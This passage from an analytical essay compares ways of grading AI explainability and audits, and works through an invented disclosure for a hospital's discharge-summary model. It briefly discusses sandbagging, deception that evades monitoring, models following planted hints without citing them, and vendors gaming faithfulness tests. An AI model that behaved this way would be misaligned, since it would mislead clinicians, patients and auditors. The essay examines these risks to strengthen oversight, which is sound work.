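The European Commission's science service assessed whether the draft could support the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. Its report, *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), rates how well the draft covers each relevant article, with 1 meaning complete coverage in the right detail. The draft scored 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency. The transparency score was low partly because the Act requires detailed instructions for use, while the draft mostly concerns explanations of behaviour. The reviewers agreed on the scores by discussion, so the difference between 0.22 and 0.38 matters less than the gap between both and 0.75.

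They recommended using parts of the draft in European standards, especially its rules on logging. But they found that terms such as "detailed" and "appropriate" needed sharper definitions. They also found it unclear how an assessor could test the highest levels systematically. Four years after IEEE published the standard, *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) concluded that developers still had no universally applicable guide to building systems that explain themselves.

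### Grading the method, the explanation or the audit

Three other proposals document things that IEEE 7001 largely omits. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposes a fact sheet for describing an explanation method, such as LIME. The Explanation Cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in October 2026 describe how far a person should trust a single explanation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grades for the checking behind a developer's claims.

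| Design | What it covers | Who does the checking | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Sheets | An explanation method | The method's developer | A completed sheet for LIME |
| Explanation Cards | One explanation of one decision | The company that provides the explanation | Mathematical guarantees and two example cards |
| AI Assurance Levels | An audit of a frontier developer | Independent auditors | Early pilots at the lowest level |

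A Fact Sheet has 36 items in five groups, which cover what the method can explain, how people use it, how good its explanations are, what security risks it creates, and how its developer tested it. The items include the intended audience and the knowledge that audience needs, soundness (how closely an explanation agrees with the model), and completeness (how many cases an explanation applies to).

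The hypothetical lender from earlier, which penalises low income combined with debt, shows how soundness and completeness differ. Suppose it explains a refusal with the rule "we refuse anyone with an income below €30,000 and debt above €5,000". Everyone who fits that rule scores below the pass mark of 50, so the rule is perfectly sound. But if only 150 of 1,000 applicants fit it, its completeness is 15%, and it doesn't explain the other refusals.

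Sokol and Flach warn that a method can lose its good properties when someone implements it or applies it to new data, so a bank that reads the explainability fact sheet for LIME still has to test LIME on its own model. Sokol and Flach demonstrate the sheet by filling one in, which can't show whether buyers who read it choose better methods. The sheet has 36 items and suits an engineer much better than a purchasing officer.

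### What an Explanation Card contains

The Explanation Card for a refused loan, part of which appeared earlier, is for the applicant. It has four parts.

| Part | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Open a savings account and save 100 marks to get the loan |
| Stability of the advice | Saving more is fine, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account; housing and other loans make no difference |
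| Stability around the applicant | Similar applicants under 26.5, with no checking account and less than 100 marks saved, get the same refusal and the same advice |
| Caveat | A new job or a change in the number of dependants may alter the decision |

To write the second part, the provider has to find a range of values around the suggested change within which the model always approves. The invented lender can do this by hand. Its applicant has an income of €28,000 and a debt of €8,000, and would pass with an income of €30,000. At that income, the score is

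40 + 30 − 2 × debt

which stays at 50 or more until debt exceeds €10,000. The card could therefore promise approval at any income from €30,000 upwards, provided that debt doesn't rise above €10,000.

The third part would show a weakness in the lender's original wording, "we would have approved you if your income were €2,000 higher". The lender would still refuse someone who earned one euro less than this applicant and then gained €2,000, because their income would be €29,999. The advice to "reach €30,000" works for both applicants.

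The cards make the provider responsible for working out what an explanation does and doesn't support, which is fair because an applicant can't examine the model. They would also reveal when an explanation is nearly useless. A bank with an erratic model, for example, would find that its advice held only within a tiny range. The bank would then have a strong reason not to issue a card, so a law or a buyer would probably have to require one.

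Günther and colleagues present the design, the mathematics and a legal analysis as their main contributions, but not a trial with applicants. They cite VanNostrand and colleagues, who found that people understand counterfactuals more easily when these cover a region of values instead of a single point. Researchers could test the cards by giving applicants a few possible changes in their lives and counting how often they correctly predict the lender's next decision.

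### Grading the audit behind a claim

Brundage and colleagues address the problem that developers of frontier models mostly check their own work. Their four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much an outsider can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Typical length and rough cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; \$300,000–600,000 | Use of the model, its written reasoning and the company's statements | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that are hard to draw out |
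| 2, moderate | Months; \$1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As level 3, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

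They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They describe the cost figures as loose estimates.

These levels help in judging claims about a model's internal workings. Suppose a developer says it examined its model's internal activity and found no sign of deception. A level 1 auditor mostly has to take the company's word for what it did internally. Level 2 auditors could repeat some of the company's evaluations and use the model's internals to investigate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Auditors do comprehensive interpretability research only at level 3 and above.

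The grade applies to the audit, not the model, so a buyer could easily misread it. A level 3 audit might end with the auditors very confident that nobody understands the model. Anyone advertising "Assurance Level 2" should have to print the audit's conclusion beside it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by scoring a company's procedures and its results separately, from "lagging" to "industry leading". A company with an excellent process for deciding what to publish can still get a low score for what it publishes.

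Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". They want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the underlying facts change, for instance when the developer updates the model. Their only evidence that the scheme works comes from early pilots at level 1, which show that auditors can do the work but not that buyers or insurers interpret the levels correctly. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing, but also the most experience of it.

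### A single score for explainability

A company may prefer one number that it can track every week. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes an "Explainability Debt Score" for systems already in use. It starts by rating the quality of the explanation for each decision:

quality = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

For SHAP, confidence is how much of the variation in the model's predictions the few most important inputs account for. Agreement is how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the inputs, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Stability is whether similar decisions continue to get similar explanations over time. The score is then the share of decisions for which even the best available explanation falls below a chosen quality threshold:

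score = poorly explained decisions in the sample / all decisions in the sample

The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Pathak applied the score to a fraud detection system that processed 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. Auditors had asked why the system refused one transaction, and the team could not explain the refusal to the required standard. The score on the day of the audit was 0.23.

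That figure combines types of decision with very different scores. Transactions above \$10,000 scored 0.62 and accounted for 78% of the poorly explained decisions. If the sample reflects a normal day, similar proportions should apply on other normal days.

| Transactions | Per day | Poorly explained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above \$10,000 | About 14,500 | About 9,000 | 0.62 |
| All others | About 35,500 | About 2,500 | 0.07 |
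| Total | 50,000 | 11,500 | 0.23 |

A manager who saw only the total would think the company could explain three in four decisions, when it could explain fewer than two in five of the large ones. Part of this gap may come from the threshold, because Pathak requires a quality of 0.90 for large transactions, and a lower threshold for the others would raise their score. Pathak recognises the general problem and adds a separate daily check on critical types of decision, but that check also gives a yes-or-no result.

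The total also gave no warning, because it was within Pathak's acceptable limit of 0.25 on the day the auditors found the failure. Pathak argues that the trend would have predicted trouble six months earlier, but nobody was calculating the score at the time, so this is hindsight. The published figures are inconsistent too. The reported rise of 0.008 a week would add 0.42 over a year, far more than the score's final value.

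Even a score of 0 would not mean that the explanations were true. None of the three components tests faithfulness by changing an input and checking the effect, and SHAP and LIME can agree on a wrong ranking. They can also disagree for harmless reasons. For the invented lender's applicant, both methods rank debt above income if SHAP compares the applicant with a typical applicant. If SHAP uses a typical approved applicant instead, it ranks income first and agreement drops from 1 to −1. With perfect confidence and stability, quality then falls from 1.0 to 0.4 (or to 0.7 if agreement is rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and both values are below 0.90. The lender could therefore improve its score by choosing the comparison that makes the methods agree, without improving its explanations.

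The formula doesn't include the audience, although Pathak assigns human validation to another part of TRACE. Pathak describes only one test, an analysis of this system done after the audit, and it doesn't show that auditors or customers understand decisions better when the score is low. A bank using the score could publish it for each type of transaction, along with how many auditors, given only the explanation, correctly predicted whether a changed transaction would still be refused.

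## A graded disclosure for a frontier model, worked through

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a frontier language model to draft discharge summaries, which tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital and what to do next. The model reads a patient's record and writes, for example, "Stop ibuprofen," giving poor kidney function (a blood creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL) as the reason. A doctor checks and signs every draft.

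The disclosure below is an illustration, and all its results are invented. It replaces the yes-or-no answer that a purchasing form might require about interpretability with four narrower claims, one for each group that relies on the model. The brackets contain percentages and their 95% intervals.

| | Clinician | Hospital's reviewer | Regulator | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | How closely to check a draft | Whether to trust the model's reasons when investigating a mistake | How closely to supervise the vendor | Whether to ask for a correction |
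| Claim | Doctors who check drafts notice wrong doses | The facts the model cites affected what it wrote | The vendor's search for hidden faults finds most of them | Patients know that AI drafted the summary, who checked it and how to report a mistake |
| Test | 60 doctors each check one draft with a planted wrong dose | Testers change the cited fact in 200 records and run the model again | Auditors plant faults in 20 copies of the model | 50 patients read a notice and answer three questions |
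| Result | 51 noticed (85%; 74–92%) | 164 reasons passed (82%; 76–87%) | The vendor found 13 (65%; 43–82%), and none in the product itself | 36 answered correctly (72%; 58–83%) |
| Scope | Adult wards; wrong doses only | Adult wards; only the facts the model cites | Planted faults only | English-speaking adults |
| Checked by | A university team | The vendor; an outside laboratory repeated 50 cases | An auditor with access to the model's internals | The hospital's patient office |
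| Expires | After a year, or when the vendor updates the model | After six months, or when the vendor updates the model | With each new version | When the notice changes |

The top row follows Orgad and colleagues' advice that interpretability researchers specify their audience and the decisions their findings support. IEEE 7001 also separates audiences, but its levels are based on which features a system has, while each result here comes from a test.

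Only the reviewer's claim concerns faithfulness. A doctor can check a dose against the record without knowing why the model wrote it, but a reviewer investigating the same bad advice given to five patients needs to know what led the model to give it. The regulator's result is fairly weak, because a search that detects 65% of faults and finds nothing would reduce a 10% suspicion of a fault only to about 4%, by the formula for failed searches given earlier.

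### Where the design comes from

Safety engineers already set out claims and evidence in a similar way, in what is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Industries that use safety cases include car manufacturing, health care and high-rise construction. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

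The table doesn't include arguments for its claims, so a real disclosure should add a sentence or two for each. For the reviewer, the argument is that if the creatinine result led the model to write "Stop ibuprofen", changing that result to a normal value should remove the instruction. Writing this down exposes a weakness, because a patient who also has a stomach ulcer should stop ibuprofen anyway, so the instruction could remain even if creatinine had influenced the first draft. The four claims also fall well short of a safety case, because they don't argue that the product is safe.

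The details to report about each test come from STREAM, a standard for describing tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, such as whether a report gives the number of test items, the exact model version and the uncertainty of the result. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. To discourage superficial answers, the criteria require specifics, such as the question-writers' experience, in addition to how the developer built the test.

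STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not the test itself, so a bad test could still get a good grade. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on three leading models. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly satisfied by at least one report. No report satisfied the other seven, which included stating what result would prove the developer's conclusions wrong. Grading still requires judgement, as the researchers sometimes disagreed about a grade and settled a few by majority vote.

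The hospital should demand more evidence when the stakes are higher. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance on drugs, bases a model's risk on how heavily a decision relies on it and how much harm a wrong decision could do. In one example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full each vial is, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. A wrong volume could still do serious harm, but the decision relies less on the model, so the risk is medium. The FDA wants stricter performance criteria for high-risk models.

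The guidance doesn't cover discharge summaries, but its reasoning applies to them. A wrong dose could kill a patient whether or not a doctor checks the draft, but a careful check makes the hospital less reliant on the model. If the hospital later sent out drafts unchecked, it should demand stronger evidence.

Engineers who simulate medical devices already grade their evidence. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), which excludes machine learning, describes levels of rigour for each part of the evidence. Depending on the risk, a company might check its simulation against one physical sample, several, or a statistically meaningful number. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* sets different acceptance criteria for two uses of a simulation because one relies on it more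 heavily. *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* concludes that its model is credible for low-to-medium-risk uses under one way of running the tests, which is much more useful to a regulator than a yes-or-no answer.

### 164 reasons out of 200

For the reviewer's test, the testers chose one reason at random from each of 200 summaries. A clinician changed only the fact cited in that reason, for instance replacing a creatinine of 2.1 with a normal 0.9, and ran the model again. If the instruction changed accordingly, the reason counted as faithful. This happened 164 times, so the estimated rate *p* is 164 / 200 = 82%.

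Another 200 summaries would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate, where *n* is the number of tests and *z* is 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With these numbers:

(0.82 + 0.0096 ± 0.0541) / 1.0192 = 76.1% to 86.7%

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests of language models, because the usual textbook intervals tend to be too narrow. In its simulations with 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

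Suppose the hospital requires at least 80% of reasons to be faithful. The estimate of 82% meets this threshold, but the lower bound of 76.1% does not.

| Result | 95% interval | Estimate at least 80%? | Lower bound at least 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 of 200 (82%) | 76.1–86.7% | Yes | No |
| 172 of 200 (86%) | 80.5–90.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 1,312 of 1,600 (82%) | 80.0–83.8% | Yes | Yes |

The choice of rule matters because a model with a true rate of 78% would score 80% or more in over a quarter of 200-reason tests. A hospital that looks only at the estimate will therefore sometimes buy a model that fails the hospital's standard. It could reasonably accept that risk while doctors check every draft, and switch to the lower bound if it wanted to send drafts out unchecked.

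The interval is also accurate only if the 200 results are independent, so the testers took one reason from each summary. If they had taken four reasons from each of 50 summaries, and reasons from the same summary tended to pass or fail together, the 200 results might have been only as informative as 100 independent ones, and the interval would then be 73% to 88%. The effect can be much larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports standard errors that more than tripled once the calculation allowed for related questions. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a similar correction typically made the intervals for individual models about four times as wide.

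A language model can also write different drafts from an identical record, so some of the 164 instructions may have changed by chance. If one draft in ten would have changed without any edit, the corrected rate would be roughly

(0.82 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 80%

The testers should therefore also run each unedited record twice and report how often the instruction changes.

### Lower scores in published studies

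The invented 82% is far higher than what published tests on medical exam questions have found. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six language models answer 150 questions and cite the clinical concepts behind each answer. When the researchers removed each cited concept from the question and asked again, the answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on 100 questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing a step of the model's stated reasoning from the question changed the answer about 10% of the time.

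These figures don't mean that 77% or 90% of the reasons were false, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer. A model that used all of them could still answer correctly after losing one. This may also explain why concepts behind correct answers passed less often (21%) than concepts behind wrong ones (40%) in the study by Bolla and colleagues. Chance may have affected the scores too. In the study's worked example, removing "DiGeorge syndrome" counts as changing the answer, although the case as printed doesn't mention that diagnosis.

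An instruction to stop a drug may depend on a single blood result, so a discharge product could score much higher than these models did. But a vendor reporting 82% should explain the difference, which might be due to an easier test.

The reviewer's test also can't detect facts that influenced a draft but aren't among its stated reasons. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines faithfulness more broadly, as a match between how much each concept affects the answer and how often the explanations cite it. When Afolabi and colleagues added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. An incorrect note from an earlier admission could influence a discharge summary in the same way. Testers could add such notes to some records and count how often the draft reflects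 one without citing it.

### A purchase is yes or no in the end

The hospital eventually has to make a yes-or-no decision about the contract, and it needs the grades to apply its 80% rule when it does. A different hospital can apply a stricter rule to the same evidence.

Besides buying or rejecting the model outright, the hospital could buy it for adult wards only, turn off the stated reasons until they pass, or ask the vendor for a larger test.

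The objection is partly right. No statistical formula can establish that 80% is the right threshold for the hospital, and after the purchase its staff may remember only that the product passed. Recording the result and its expiry date beside the decision would help if someone reads them.

### Gaming the score

A vendor could inflate the 82% without making the model's reasons any more faithful, most simply by repeating the test and publishing the best result. A model with a true rate of 78% would score 164 or more in about one test in ten, but a vendor that ran five tests would have about a 40% chance of getting such a score at least once. STREAM's criteria help here because developers who follow them report the number of runs and whether they chose their thresholds in advance.

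The size of the edits also matters. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models asked to explain an answer by changing the input until the answer changed usually edited far more than necessary, which made changing the answer trivial. A vendor could pass just as easily by deleting every kidney result instead of changing one creatinine value. The choice of edits affects the result even when nobody intends to cheat. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people predict a model's answers, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers had changed the questions.

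Test format can also hide real differences between models. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose a single answer. On a harder version that required them to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A hospital comparing two vendors should therefore check that both used the same format.

Vendors could also train the model to cite only obvious facts that are certain to pass. Planted notes would expose some of this, since the model would follow them without citing them. An outside tester with secret cases could prevent the cruder tricks, but Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that an adversary may be able to game any set of monitoring measures. So the objection partly stands, but it applies even more strongly to a checkbox, which a vendor can pass by writing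 "yes".

### Buyers without a statistician

Shen and colleagues examined two government purchasing checklists, including Canada's Directive, to see which items experts can verify. They assumed that enough qualified experts were available. A small hospital may have none, but it could still use a sentence such as "in about one case in five, the reason given did not affect the instruction", so the disclosure should begin with sentences like that.

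A small hospital could also run its own short test. If 20 reasons out of 20 passed, the Wilson lower bound would be 84%, enough to meet the threshold. A model with a true pass rate of 90% would get all 20 right only about 12% of the time, so a single failure shouldn't rule a product out, but it would be a good reason to ask for more evidence.

The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. If a clinician takes 15 minutes to edit a record and compare the drafts, 200 cases take 50 hours, and three other claims in the disclosure also need testing. A vendor can spread the cost over all its customers, but results from another hospital's wards may not hold locally, as happened with the sepsis model. The objection therefore holds for a small hospital buying alone, unless a group of buyers or a public body pays for local tests.

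### Trade secrets

Most of the disclosure reveals little about how the vendor built the model. The tests for the clinician, reviewer and patient require only running the product and reading its output. A competitor would learn that 82% of reasons passed, which might embarrass the vendor but wouldn't help the competitor copy the model.

The regulator's claim is different, because the auditor needs access to the model's internals. STREAM offers a workable way to handle sensitive details, in which the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that body's statement instead. McCaslin and colleagues designed this mainly for details that could help someone build a weapon, but also to protect proprietary methods.

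This answers most of the objection, but the public has to trust the independent body, so the disclosure should identify who it is, what it saw and who paid it. The vendor also has good reason to keep most of the 200 test cases secret, because it or a competitor could otherwise train a model to pass them. Publishing one or two sample cases would still let a reader judge how realistic the test was.

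### Tested performance without understanding

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used examples from medicine to argue that understanding how a system works may matter less than testing how well it performs. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and some treatments with convincing explanations turned out not to help. On this view, the hospital should test whether the summaries are accurate and safe, and shouldn't give up accuracy for better explanations.

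The Epic sepsis model supports London's view, since understanding its weights would not have revealed how many cases it missed. The language models in the study by Bolla and colleagues also give a buyer little reason to choose on faithfulness alone. MedGemma answered the most questions correctly (87%), although only 23% of its cited concepts passed the removal test. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest pass rate, 33%, but answered 82% of questions correctly. Bolla and colleagues plausibly warn that a model which is right for the wrong reasons may fail with unusual patients, but they didn't test this.

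This objection is largely right. The disclosure has a serious gap, because none of its four claims covers how often drafts contain mistakes. The hospital should ask for that figure first, measured on its own wards, and reject a product that makes too many mistakes, however faithful its reasons are.

But performance tests cover only the situations someone thought to test. An accuracy test on past patients would not have exposed the danger of the asthma weight in the pneumonia model. A drug also stays the same after its trials, whereas a vendor can change a language model at any time, so earlier results may no longer apply. And when a harmful summary reaches a patient, the reviewer can't use an overall accuracy figure to work out which fact in the record led to the error, or which other patients' summaries need checking.
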